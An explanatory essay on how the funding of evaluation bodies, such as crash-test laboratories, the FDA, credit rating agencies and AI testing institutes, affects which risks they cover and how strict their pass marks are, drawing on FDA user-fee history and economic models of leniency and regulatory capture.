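# How the funding of evaluation bodies shapes which risks they measure

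## What is an evaluation body, and who can pay for it?

An evaluation body is an organisation that tests, reviews, inspects, certifies or accredits products, firms or other evaluators for safety or quality. Examples include drug regulators, crash-test laboratories, hospital accreditors, bank examiners and the government institutes that now test AI models. An evaluation body's funding formula is the set of rules on who pays it, on what basis, what it may spend the money on and who can withdraw the money. Critics of many of these bodies suspect that the formula affects the bodies' findings.

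The Nissan Altima, a midsize saloon car, shows where the suspicion comes from. Nissan advertises that the 2025 model earned five stars overall, the top mark, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for road safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit laboratory, gives the 2022 to 2026 models its lowest grade, "poor", for protection in a side crash. According to IIHS's *2026 Nissan Altima* rating sheet, the driver dummy's head slid down past the airbag and struck the window sill hard. The five stars Nissan advertises are an overall mark, but the gap seems to hold for side crashes alone, where VehicleFlaws, a website that compiles NHTSA's data, also lists five stars for the 2026 model.

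The two laboratories hit the car with different barriers. The one IIHS uses weighs 4,200 pounds and has a front end like an SUV's, while the agency's weighs 3,015 pounds and sits lower than the dummies' heads. Taxpayers fund the agency and insurers fund IIHS. Insurers pay when drivers get hurt, which may be why IIHS has the harder test, but the two organisations differ in more than their funding.

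### Where the money comes from

A user fee is a charge that a firm pays for a service it requests, such as the review of its product. The standard example is the fee that drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since Congress authorised it in 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* explains that a fee differs from a tax because the payer has a choice, as visitors to national parks do when they could have stayed at home. Drug companies have less choice than park visitors because they cannot sell a new drug without a review, but they decide whether and when to apply.

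A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, usually in proportion to each firm's size, and is not tied to any single assessment. Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities, which oversees energy, water and petroleum safety, is funded by levies and licence fees and receives no money directly from the government. Some regulators combine a levy with fees for specific work. *Regulatory Fee Setting Calculations Need Greater Transparency*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills an hourly rate for inspections and licensing work, then recovers most of its remaining costs through annual fees. The US "user fee" for tobacco is a levy despite its name, because tobacco companies owe it according to their market share, whether or not they ask the FDA for anything.

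An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body, usually year by year. Appropriations fund almost all of the FDA's food safety work. Donations come from foundations and individuals. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, relies mainly on donations.

Insurers are unusual payers because they are neither the firms under test nor the public. They have their own stake in the results, since they pay the claims. More than 100 insurance companies support the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and together they write 94% of private car liability premiums in the United States, according to the IIHS *Membership* page.

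These sources overlap with an arrangement called "assessed party pays", in which the firm under assessment pays its assessor and often chooses it too. In credit rating, this is usually called "issuer pays". A drug company also pays the FDA to review its application, but it cannot choose a competing agency instead. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes, most of them American, and sort auditors by who selects them. They expect public bodies to answer to public scrutiny, and auditors chosen by the audited firm to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again. They add that experts appointed by a government may also have conflicts of interest, for instance through consulting work.

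Support can also be in kind, such as free use of an AI model, computing credits or test data. IIHS buys the cars for its regular tests from dealers. If a carmaker wants a test outside the schedule, it reimburses the institute for the vehicle, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. The Nissan Altima's "good" rating for small overlap front crashes, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits the barrier, is based on tests that Nissan ran itself. IIHS publishes the measurements, and one car is not evidence of favouritism. But IIHS's *Member groups* page describes the institute as "wholly supported" by insurers and their associations, which leaves out the help from carmakers.

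How common are mixtures? The OECD's *Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators* reports a 2021 survey of economic regulators, the bodies that oversee sectors such as energy, water and transport. Half of them live on fees alone, 28% on the national budget alone and 22% on both. The survey counts levies and charges for single services together as fees, so it understates the mixing. The FDA is a mixture at every level, as figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) show for the 2026 fiscal year, in millions of dollars:

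| FDA programme | Appropriations | Fees | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | 685 | 1,813 | 73% |
| Biologics, such as vaccines | 259 | 342 | 57% |
| Medical devices | 455 | 459 | 50% |
| Animal drugs and foods | 218 | 61 | 22% |
| Human foods | 1,171 | 13 | 1% |
| Tobacco | 0 | 688 | 100% |
| Whole agency, with overheads | 3,427 | 3,641 | 52% |

A year earlier, appropriations still made up slightly more than half of the agency's funding. Companies pay for nearly three quarters of its drug programme but almost none of its food programme, although both are under the same commissioner.

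### The four parts of a funding formula

GAO's *Federal User Fees*, a design guide for American agencies, divides fee design into setting, collecting, using and reviewing the fee. GAO is concerned with whether a fee is efficient, fair, sufficient and cheap to run. Finding out whether money influences an evaluation body's verdicts requires a slightly different division: who pays, what the payment is tied to, what it may be spent on, and who can stop it.

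Two bodies can have the same payer but be paid on different terms. A body that charges by the hour for inspections earns more with each one, while an annual levy raises the same amount however many inspections take place. Among the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 19% charge for specific acts such as processing a licence application, and most of the others charge periodically, based on the revenue or activity of the firms they oversee. Payment can also depend on promised performance. The FDA negotiates its fees with manufacturers, and the agreements include goals for how fast it will review their products.

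Earmarks, which restrict money to a named purpose, matter most when risks change. An FDA commissioner who came to worry more about contaminated lettuce than slow drug reviews could not spend drug companies' fees on food safety, because the law reserves them for work on drugs. According to GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013), narrow limits strengthen Congress's control over the money but weaken the agency's ability to shift it as needs change. By contrast, for 38% of fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, fee income can go outside the regulator's own budget, usually to the central government.

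A legislature can often cut off a body's funding, and often has the chance to do so every year. Nine in ten regulators in the survey have their budgets decided annually. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point", a moment when outsiders can most easily put pressure on a regulator, and regards annual votes as easier to exploit than multi-year ones. The FDA's fees for drugs and devices lapse every five years unless Congress renews them, and the present authority for drug fees covers fiscal years up to 2027. The FDA may also collect medical product fees only if Congress appropriates a certain amount of public money. The Irish utilities commission's funding is harder to cut off, because the commission approves its own budget and sets the levy to match.

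Private funders can stop paying. The 2025 to 2029 strategic plan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety makes keeping current members the primary focus of its work with the insurance industry. The institute could close if many insurers left, though no single insurer could close it by leaving.

### Risk coverage and severity threshold

If money changes an evaluator's work, one place the change should appear is its risk coverage, meaning the set of harms it looks for and the share of its effort each receives. For years, IIHS ran its moderate overlap front test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, with a single dummy in the driver's seat. Eventually every car earned a good rating. In 2022 the engineers added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver. In the new test, the 2024 Altima got a good grade for its structure and for every measurement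 on the driver, but it was rated "marginal" overall because its restraints controlled the rear dummy poorly, a problem the old test could not have caught.

An evaluation body may cover less than others in one area and more in another. NHTSA puts dummies only in the front seats in its frontal test, but it also rates how easily a car rolls over, and says it is the only organisation that does so in addition to frontal and side ratings. How a body divides its attention also matters. The FDA spends 35% of its budget on drugs and 17% on food, which is a rough guide to that division.

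The severity threshold is the level of harm, or of evidence of harm, at which a result counts as a failure or triggers action. In IIHS's old roof test, for example, a machine pressed a metal plate into the roof, and engineers divided the peak force reached within the first five inches of crush by the car's weight. A ratio of at least 4 earned "good", at least 3.25 "acceptable" and at least 2.5 "marginal"; anything lower was "poor". The 2010 Buick LaCrosse withstood 19,571 pounds, a ratio of 4.90, which earned it a "good" rating. It would have missed that rating if IIHS had set the threshold at 5.

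An evaluator can also move a threshold by changing how hard the test is while keeping the same pass mark. When IIHS revised its side test in 2021, it made the barrier heavier and faster, which raised the crash energy by 82%. A drug regulator's threshold is mostly the amount of evidence it requires, such as how many trials of what size before it approves a drug, and how many reports of injury before it acts on one already on sale.

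### Two ways to be wrong

Every pass mark trades the risk of passing something dangerous against the risk of blocking something safe. Suppose 1,000 products come up for approval and 50 of them are dangerous. On an imperfect test, a lenient pass mark lets through 10 of the dangerous products and wrongly fails 95 of the 950 safe ones. A stricter mark on the same test lets through only 2 dangerous products but wrongly fails 190 safe ones.

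Whether an evaluator should pass or block a product depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the product has probability *p* of being dangerous, passing a dangerous one does harm *H*, and blocking a safe one loses benefit *B*, then passing is better when *p* × *H* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the evaluator should pass anything with less than a 10% chance of being dangerous. An evaluator that gives the lost benefit double weight will pass anything up to 2/11, or about 18%.

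Who pays for an evaluation might matter because wrongly blocking a product and letting a dangerous one through harm different people. A firm immediately feels the loss when its product is wrongly blocked, while an insurer pays claims on a dangerous product that got through. Patients who would have benefited from a blocked drug usually never learn of it, so they seldom complain.

The amount of funding an evaluator receives matters separately from its source. More data or better instruments make a test less likely to miss a real risk or report a false one, but they cost money. An underfunded evaluator may therefore make more errors of both kinds without favouring anyone, while a well-funded one may make few errors and still be biased.

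### Why cause is hard to show

NHTSA and IIHS differ in their legal obligations as well as their funding. NHTSA must put proposed changes to its ratings out for public comment, and lobbyists try to soften them, as Kelley Blue Book's *Midsize cars struggle with new rear seat safety test* points out; IIHS can change its tests without this step. In 2025 NHTSA postponed a package of new rating tests to the 2027 model year after a carmakers' group complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The following year NHTSA (2026) granted the industry's request for another 30 days to comment on adding automatic braking in reverse. A federal agency funded by insurers would presumably still have to follow the same process.

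Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and for a decade it only supported other people's safety work, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Then its board changed its mission, and William Haddon, the former and first federal highway safety chief, turned it into a research organisation. Its crash ratings began in 1995. Insurers funded it throughout, so a change of funder cannot explain the change in what it measured.

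Comparisons across many bodies have the same problem. In the OECD survey, 41% of regulators on mixed funding said they had lacked money at some point in the previous five years, a much higher share than among those with a single source. The OECD warns that this does not necessarily mean mixed funding causes shortages. Differences between sectors complicate the comparison, since 35% of transport regulators reported shortfalls against 8% of energy regulators, and the survey went out in January 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted travel. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies do more of the auditing where the risks are more critical and fewer firms dominate the market, though they say their cases do not establish cause. Because of this pattern, comparing public with private auditors partly means comparing different industries, such as nuclear power and radio equipment.

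Other changes usually accompany funding reforms. The FDA's drug fees began in 1992 alongside goals for review times, and they paid for more reviewers. If the agency's decisions changed afterwards, the source of the money, the deadlines and the extra staff could each have contributed.

To isolate the effect of funding, some researchers look for cut-offs, such as a rule that only firms above a certain size pay a fee. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so if the evaluator treats them differently, the fee is probably the reason, unless some firms have stayed small to avoid it. The result holds only for firms near the cut-off. Other researchers study cases in which one evaluator changes payer on a known date and a similar one does not, and compare how the two develop. That works if the two would otherwise have developed in the same way, which is doubtful when a legislature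 changes the funding after a scandal and tightens the law in the same bill.

The best way to isolate the effect of funding is to decide at random which firms choose and pay their own assessor. This evens out differences in law, staffing and politics between the groups. Legislatures are unlikely to assign a drug agency's funding at random, so these experiments come from smaller settings, and how far their results apply to a national regulator is a matter of judgement.

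## How can the source of money change what an evaluator measures?

Funding can change an evaluator's work even if no funder asks for a particular result. Spending restrictions can shrink one department while another grows, so they mostly change which risks the evaluator covers. Coverage is also what mostly changes when no client will pay to find a harm, or when the evaluator depends on a payer for access or data. Fear of losing a client mostly changes how severe a problem must be to count, because an assessor who needs repeat business may start to read borderline results generously. Performance targets and reluctance to anger a funder can change both.

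### Spending restrictions

A legislature that lets an evaluation body charge fees may worry that the fees will replace public money. It can prevent this by requiring the body to spend the fees only on reviewing products and not to cut the public money it already spends on review. Both conditions are reasonable, but together they mean that any later cut in public funding must fall on the body's other work.

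In an invented example, public money pays for 100 staff, of whom 80 review new products and 20 monitor products already on sale. Fees then pay for 50 more reviewers, on condition that the body keeps its 80 publicly funded ones. Later the legislature cuts the public budget by 10%, so the body must cut 10 posts. It cannot cut them from review, so it cuts all 10 from monitoring.

| Invented body | Review staff | Monitoring staff | Monitoring as a share of all staff |
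|---|---|---|---|
| Before fees | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After fees | 130 | 20 | 13% |
| After the 10% cut | 130 | 10 | 7% |

Monitoring has lost half its staff, though nobody chose this. Without the condition, an even cut would have left 18 monitors, about 13% of the staff. The table probably understates the loss, because 130 reviewers will approve more products than 80 did, and ten monitors now have to watch them all. A cautious manager might also keep a few more reviewers than the required 80, since the body would lose its fees if it fell below that number, and those posts would come out of monitoring.

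Something similar happened at the FDA. The share of its staff working on anything other than drug and biologic review fell from 86% in 1992 to 74% in 2000, according to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), although officials partly blamed the fall on pay rises that Congress had not funded.

### Targets attached to the money

It is easy to count the reviews an evaluator finishes in a year, but impossible to count the injuries prevented because a reviewer spent an extra week on a strange result. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill pupils for the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

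In the simplest version of the theory, a worker spends *t₁* hours on a task the employer can measure and *t₂* hours on one it cannot. The employer pays *a* for each hour's worth of the first task and *b* for the second. The worker's own cost *C*, in tiredness and lost free time, depends only on the total, so the worker maximises

*a* × *t₁* + *b* × *t₂* − *C*(*t₁* + *t₂*).

An extra hour is equally tiring whichever task the worker spends it on, so if the measured task is rewarded more, the worker will spend every hour on it. The worker will do some of both only if the rewards are equal. But the employer cannot reward work it cannot measure, so if the unmeasured task is essential, it must not reward the measured one either. The best contract is then a flat salary, even when the employer has a good measure of the other task.

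Evaluation bodies are usually rewarded through their budgets rather than their staff's salaries. Olson (2002) argued that FDA managers had a reason to meet their review-time goals because Congress could let the fee programme lapse if they missed them. That is a weaker incentive than a bonus for each reviewer, and the theory does not show how much weaker.

A target changes risk coverage when managers move staff from work that doesn't count toward it to reviews that do. It can also move the severity threshold, because a reviewer who runs out of time has to decide on less evidence. It is not obvious whether the threshold would rise or fall. A hurried reviewer can approve a product, reject it or ask for more data, and much depends on which of these meets the target. At the FDA, as GAO noted, a letter listing unresolved problems was enough to meet the goal, so reviewers could finish on time without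 approving anything.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one group of workers and the rest to another. Separating monitors from reviewers in this way keeps review deadlines from taking up the monitors' time, but it does not protect their jobs. In the invented body, the two groups were already separate, and half the monitors still lost their jobs.

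### Harms that no client will pay to find

A firm gains directly from a review, because it can start selling its product once the product passes. It gains much less from postmarket surveillance, the monitoring of a product for harms after it goes on sale, because surveillance is most likely to find problems. When Congress was about to renew the drug fees in 2002, industry lobbyists objected to spending them on surveillance. They argued that taxes should pay for surveillance because it was a public health function, while product review was not. Olson called this logic faulty, since review protects public health just as much. Congress let some fee money go to surveillance later that year.

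Some harms have no obvious client to pay for measuring them. Clinical trials do not reveal every dangerous interaction between drugs. When two companies' drugs are harmful only in combination, neither company has much reason to pay for the study that would show it. Harms to people who never bought the product also lack an obvious client.

A public budget could fill the gap, but the people who would benefit are often too scattered to demand it. Stigler explained why in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). A voter casts one vote on hundreds of issues, and learning about any one of them takes time, so few voters will look into a policy that costs each of them only a little. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which he estimated cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was roughly $25 a person, too little to motivate most voters, but the quota was worth a great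 deal to the oil companies. If Stigler was right, public funding will tend to miss small harms to many people for much the same reason that client funding does.

### Fear of losing a client

When the assessed party pays, a firm that dislikes a verdict can switch to another assessor, which can make leniency profitable. In a second invented example, ten clients each pay an assessor 100 to certify a product. Three of the products should fail, and half of the clients that fail leave. Failing all three costs the assessor an average of 150 in lost fees, while failing only the worst one costs 50, so leniency saves it 100 on average.

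The danger for the assessor is that one of the two products it wrongly passed will cause harm, and that people will trace the harm back to the certificate. Suppose each such exposure costs 500 and has probability *q*. The expected cost of leniency is then 2 × 500 × *q*, or 1,000*q*, so strictness pays only when *q* is above 10%. The number of bad products makes no difference, because for each one the assessor is comparing 50 in lost fees with 500*q*. Other details make a large difference:

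| Change to the example | Expected loss from failing one product | Loss from one exposure | Strictness pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| Every failed client leaves | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Each client would have stayed for five years | 250 | 500 | 50% |
| The assessor has 100 clients, and an exposure still costs it half its fees | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
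| Clients cannot change assessor | 0 | 500 | 0% |

The chance of exposure also varies with the type of harm. After a fire, investigators will probably find the faulty heater and its safety label, but they may never connect slow lung damage to the coating that caused it. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of harming people, and there is a 15% chance that anyone will then trace the harm to its certificate. The chance of exposure is 7.5%, and the assessor in the original example does better by passing the product. The same assessor could therefore be strict about fire risks and lax about lung risks without deciding to treat them differently.

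*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models the same trade-off in credit rating agencies. An agency posts its fee, studies an investment and privately learns whether it looks good or bad. It then shows a rating to the issuer, the firm selling the investment, which decides whether to buy and publish it. A bad rating would only lower the price investors will pay, so issuers never buy one, and the agency earns its fee only when it offers a good rating.

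An agency that sees a bad signal can report it and earn nothing, or give a good rating anyway and collect the fee *F*. Good and bad investments are equally common in the model, so if the agency's signal is right with probability *e*, an investment that looks bad really is bad with probability *e*. Bad investments default with probability *p*. A dishonest agency therefore gets caught with probability *e* × *p*, and then it loses its future profits *R*. It inflates the rating when

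*F* > *e* × *p* × *R*.

If a rating agency's signal about an investment is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, an agency that inflates a rating has an 18% chance of getting caught. With 500 in future profits at stake, it would inflate the rating for any fee above 90, which is 18% of 500.

In the model, a good rating is worth more to an issuer when more investors take ratings at face value, so the agency can charge a larger fee. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be most inflated in booms, when investors check less and defaults are rarer. They also expect more inflation for large or regular issuers, whose business an agency most wants to keep.

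Firms can also get milder verdicts from honest assessors by choosing or switching assessors for that purpose, a practice called assessor shopping. Suppose every rating agency is honest but mistakes a bad investment for a good one 20% of the time. If the issuer of a bad investment approaches two agencies that make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one rates it well is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. With five agencies, it is 67%. The issuer publishes the good rating and drops the others, so the market as a whole applies a lower threshold even though no agency has lowered its own.

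Competition between assessors can therefore harm the market. In the model, one honest agency is better for the market than two, because a second agency gives issuers another chance to mislead trusting investors. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. A second honest agency does harm only when there are many trusting investors. If every investor knew that issuers shop for ratings, they would treat a missing rating as a bad one, and shopping would stop working.

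### Dependence on the payer for access or data

An evaluator can test only what it can get. IIHS buys most of its cars from dealers, so a carmaker cannot stop a test by refusing to help. A body that examines an unapproved drug, a bank's loan book or an unreleased AI model cannot simply buy it. Unless the law lets the evaluator demand what it needs, the firm decides what the evaluator sees and therefore which harms it can look for. An evaluator with two weeks of access cannot look for harms that take months to appear, and one that receives only the average results of a trial cannot find out whether the product hurt a small group of patients.

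The firm may have innocent reasons for these limits, such as protecting trade secrets, but the effect on risk coverage is the same. Readers can easily miss this effect because evaluators report the tests they ran and may not mention those they could not run.

The need for access can also influence an evaluator much as a fee does. An evaluator that takes no money from a firm may still need access to the firm's next product to publish anything, attract staff or satisfy its donors. If a harsh verdict could end that access, the evaluator is in a similar position to an assessor who fears losing a client, so refusing payment removes only part of the pressure. A small evaluator that specialises in the products of two or three firms may feel the remaining pressure more strongly than a large one that can choose among many.

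### Findings that would anger a funder

Funders other than the firm under test may also dislike a finding. A legislator may want to protect a large employer in the district, and a donor may want to protect a favourite cause. An evaluator that knows this can avoid trouble by never studying questions that might produce such a finding. This is the hardest effect to detect, because it leaves no failed product or suppressed report. If the evaluator cannot avoid a question, it may require more proof than usual before it publishes a bad result, which raises the severity threshold.

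The closest theory comes from Stigler, who argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. This idea is now called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article. Stigler reasoned that an elected politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the many people who would have paid a little for each favour are unlikely to rally in support. An industry can also offer a party votes, campaign money and jobs for its workers.

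In one test, Stigler compared American states' limits on the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheeled trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for half of the variation between states. Better roads can safely carry heavier trucks, so an impartial regulator would also produce part of this pattern.

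In this account, the railways influenced regulators through politics and need not have paid their salaries, so funding an evaluator from taxes would not remove that influence. Influence can also make a standard stricter. Stigler thought that what industries most want from the state, after money, is protection from new competitors, and an expensive safety test can provide it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post on the work of the economist Sam Peltzman, gives the example of the FDA's approval requirements, because large drug companies can bear the cost much more easily than small innovators. A funder might therefore welcome a strict threshold if it mostly hurts others.

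Stigler's theory gives good reasons to expect pressure on evaluators, but much weaker reasons to expect that they will give in. Stigler also tried to explain when states began to license 11 occupations, from barbers to vets, by the size of each occupation and the share of its members who worked in large cities. He admitted that the results were not robust, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. An essay in ProMarket fifty years later lists five core weaknesses in his article, beginning with overclaiming in its most famous line, and Peltzman defends a less absolute version.

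### Reputation, liability, norms and law

Rating agencies usually argue that the need to protect their reputation keeps them honest. In a two-period version of Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency inflates its ratings in the last period because it no longer has a reputation to protect. It stays honest in the first period only if future profits count more than 1 / (*e* × *p*) times as much as present ones, which is about 5.6 times with the 18% chance of getting caught used earlier. That is possible at the start of a boom, when an agency expects far more business to come, but unlikely at the end of one.

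Even this may overstate how much reputation keeps agencies honest, because the model assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues call somewhat extreme. Where harms are slow or hard to trace, an evaluator's reputation gives it little reason to be strict.

Concern for its reputation can also make an evaluator too strict. According to Olson, before 1992 scholars blamed slow drug approvals partly on the FDA's fear of approving a drug that would later cause a tragedy.

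Liability raises the cost of exposure. If a court could make the invented assessor pay 5,000 for each wrongly passed product, strictness would be more profitable whenever the chance of exposure was above 1%. American rating agencies faced little of this pressure when Bolton and colleagues were writing, since they had won most lawsuits by arguing that ratings were free speech and came with ample disclaimers. Liability probably does more to tighten severity thresholds than to widen risk coverage, because it is easier to sue an evaluator over a wrong verdict than over a question it never took up. An evaluator that fears lawsuits may also respond by certifying less.

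Professional norms matter most where money is not tied to measured results. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus. Workers on a fixed salary do not mind how they divide that effort, so they will divide it as their employer prefers. A strong reward for one task overrides this willingness. Norms also depend on having enough staff to act on them. A conscientious monitor may refuse to ignore a worrying report, but cannot do the work of ten colleagues who are no longer there.

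A legal mandate can require an evaluator to look for a harm that no one would pay it to find, but a mandate without money or consequences may achieve little. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review each new drug application. The agency seldom, if ever, met the limit, and Olson suggests this was partly because the law offered no reward for doing so.

Laws may work better when they change what the client can do. In Bolton and colleagues' model, if issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies, neither agency would gain by inflating its ratings and no issuer could shop for a better one. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three largest agencies to agree to a milder reform, under which issuers would pay for the initial analysis in advance, whatever the rating. In the model, this ends inflation, but issuers can still hide bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues would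 also make agencies publish every rating an issuer has paid for. An agency paid in advance has less reason to be careful, since it gets the same fee for careless work, so Bolton and colleagues also want a regulator to check the agencies' methods.

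## What did drug companies' fees lead the FDA to spend its effort on?

In its first ten years, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 led the FDA to put much more effort into reviewing new drugs quickly, while staff numbers fell across the rest of the agency. Congress has since let the agency spend some of the fees on monitoring drugs for harm after they go on sale. The agency and the companies renegotiate the fee agreement every five years, and most of it still concerns review.

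### Why the FDA began to charge

The FDA resisted fees for about three decades. From the 1950s, federal budget officials suggested that companies pay for the agency's services, and the agency replied that the public should pay because drug review existed to protect the public. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* describes how the budget office in the 1960s considered cutting the agency's appropriation by the amount it thought fees should raise, about a third of the FDA's budget. John Gardner, the health secretary, objected that fees would be "a highly regressive tax on food and drugs" because companies would pass the cost on to patients. Drug companies also firmly opposed fees, because under the rules of the time the money would have gone to the Treasury and would not have sped up reviews.

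By 1992 Congress was worried about a large backlog of drug applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002). The new fee on drug companies probably appealed to both them and the FDA because the agency could keep the money but had to spend it on speeding up reviews. Companies had also caused some of the delays. Woodcock and Junod write that companies expected a slow response and used the wait to finish incomplete applications.

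### What companies pay and what they get

Until 2017 drug companies paid three kinds of fee, each meant to raise a third of the total: a fee for each application, an annual fee for each factory and an annual fee for each product on sale. The annual fees gave the agency a steady income even though it could not predict how many applications would arrive. Congress then replaced both annual fees with a single "program fee" for each approved product, which is meant to raise 80% of the total. An application with clinical data cost $313,320 in the 2002 fiscal year and $4.3 million in 2025, when the program fee was just over $400,000 per product, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Many applicants pay nothing, mainly because their drug treats a rare disease or they are small firms submitting their first application.

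Most of the money now comes from a fee that a company owes for as long as its drug stays on the market. Each year the FDA uses a formula in the law to calculate a target for its total fee income, then sets the fees to meet it. Approving one more drug adds almost nothing to the agency's budget, because the same total is divided among more products. This weakens the simplest suspicion about the fees, that the agency earns more by approving more drugs.

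The stronger pressure comes from the renewal of the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry representatives agree on performance goals, which the health secretary sends to Congress in a letter separate from the law. Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). If the fees lapsed, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers.

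The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) reprints the first set of goals, which required the FDA to act within 12 months on 55% of the new drug applications it received in 1994. The target rose to 90% by 1997, with a six-month limit for drugs that promised a major benefit. The agency also had to clear its overdue applications within two years. The 1997 renewal cut the standard limit to ten months by 2002 and added goals for meetings with companies, such as answering a meeting request within 14 days and writing the minutes within 30. FDA reviewers estimated that one comprehensive meeting used between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, and the agency scheduled 1,361 meetings of all kinds in 2001.

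### The floor under public spending

To keep the fees from replacing public money, Congress set conditions that the FDA must meet each year. After adjusting for inflation, the agency's total appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least as high as in 1997, and it must spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did that year. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the minimum for drug review was $288 million in 2025, and the agency spent $399 million of public money.

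Part of the floor comes from the FDA's extra spending in 1997. In the 1990s the agency did not know exactly how much it had spent on review until the year ended, so to be safe it spent more than the floor required, usually by 3% to 10%. It exceeded the floor by 23% in 1996 and 18% in 1997, partly because it was pushing to meet the first set of goals. Congress then made actual 1997 spending the new floor, which made that year's extra $22 million a permanent requirement. Adjusted for inflation, it accounts for about $43 million of the 2025 floor.

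The FDA now spends 39% more than the required minimum, so the rule no longer forces it to cut other work when public money is short. In the 1990s, its spending was much closer to the minimum.

### Faster reviews and a smaller staff for everything else

The table shows spending on the review programme in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The figures from 2021 onwards include some monitoring of drugs already on the market.

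| Fiscal year | Fees | Public money | Share from fees | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0 | 120 | 0% | 1,277 |
| 2000 | 147 | 168 | 47% | 2,346 |
| 2021 | 1,109 | 390 | 74% | 4,461 |
| 2023 | 1,251 | 435 | 74% | 4,807 |
| 2025 | 1,360 | 399 | 77% | 5,153 |

The fees greatly sped up approvals at first. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) found that the median approval time fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001 for standard drugs, and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs. For standard drugs with an ingredient new to the American market, however, the median fell to 13 months in 1998 and then rose to 20. The FDA also approved a smaller share of standard applications in the first round of review, down from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

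Between 1992 and 2000, the FDA's review programme gained 1,069 staff-years and the rest of the agency lost 1,165, leaving the total at about 9,000. The FDA reported that it was inspecting fewer medical device makers and no longer routinely inspected those making lower-risk devices. Reviews of generic drugs took longer than before 1992, and the Congressional Research Service blamed this mainly on the loss of resources to new drugs.

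Unfunded pay rises, which officials partly blamed for the cuts, were probably a larger cause than the FDA's overspending on review. The pay rises cost the agency about $250 million between 1994 and 2001, according to GAO, while the overspending came to about $107 million over nine years. Most of the budget increases the FDA did receive were earmarked for programmes such as tobacco and food safety, so it could not use them for general pay. The fee law's spending floor protected review, so the cuts fell on everything else.

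The review staff were also under strain. Each year between 1998 and 2000, 10.5% of the FDA's medical officers left, compared with 4.7% at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Among the FDA's statisticians, 14.1% left each year, about twice the government average. Officials said reviewers were giving up training to meet the deadlines. Reviewers of biologics, such as vaccines, averaged 12 days of training and professional development a year, although the agency recommended about 20. In a survey of drug and biotechnology companies, the share that said reviewers' lack of expertise was slowing approvals rose from 17% in 1995 to 27% in 2000. Industry salaries also drew experienced reviewers away, so the workload was not the only reason for the turnover.

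### Vioxx and the reform of 2007

Until 2002 the FDA could not spend any fee money on monitoring the safety of drugs after approval. The renewal of the fee law that year let it use fees to monitor new drugs for two years after approval, or three if the drug needed special precautions. Officials defended the limit by saying that most side effects come to light in the first two or three years. They planned to spend $71 million on this work over five years and to hire 100 people, but $71 million was only about 5% of the fees the agency collected in that period.

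In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had approved Vioxx in 1999, and Congress had meant the new monitoring money mainly for drugs with applications from October 2002 onwards, so the money could do little for a drug like Vioxx. The FDA also had limited legal power. An earlier trial had found signs of heart risks in 2000, but a warning took nearly two years to reach the label because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The FDA also had no general power to order a safety trial of a drug already on sale.

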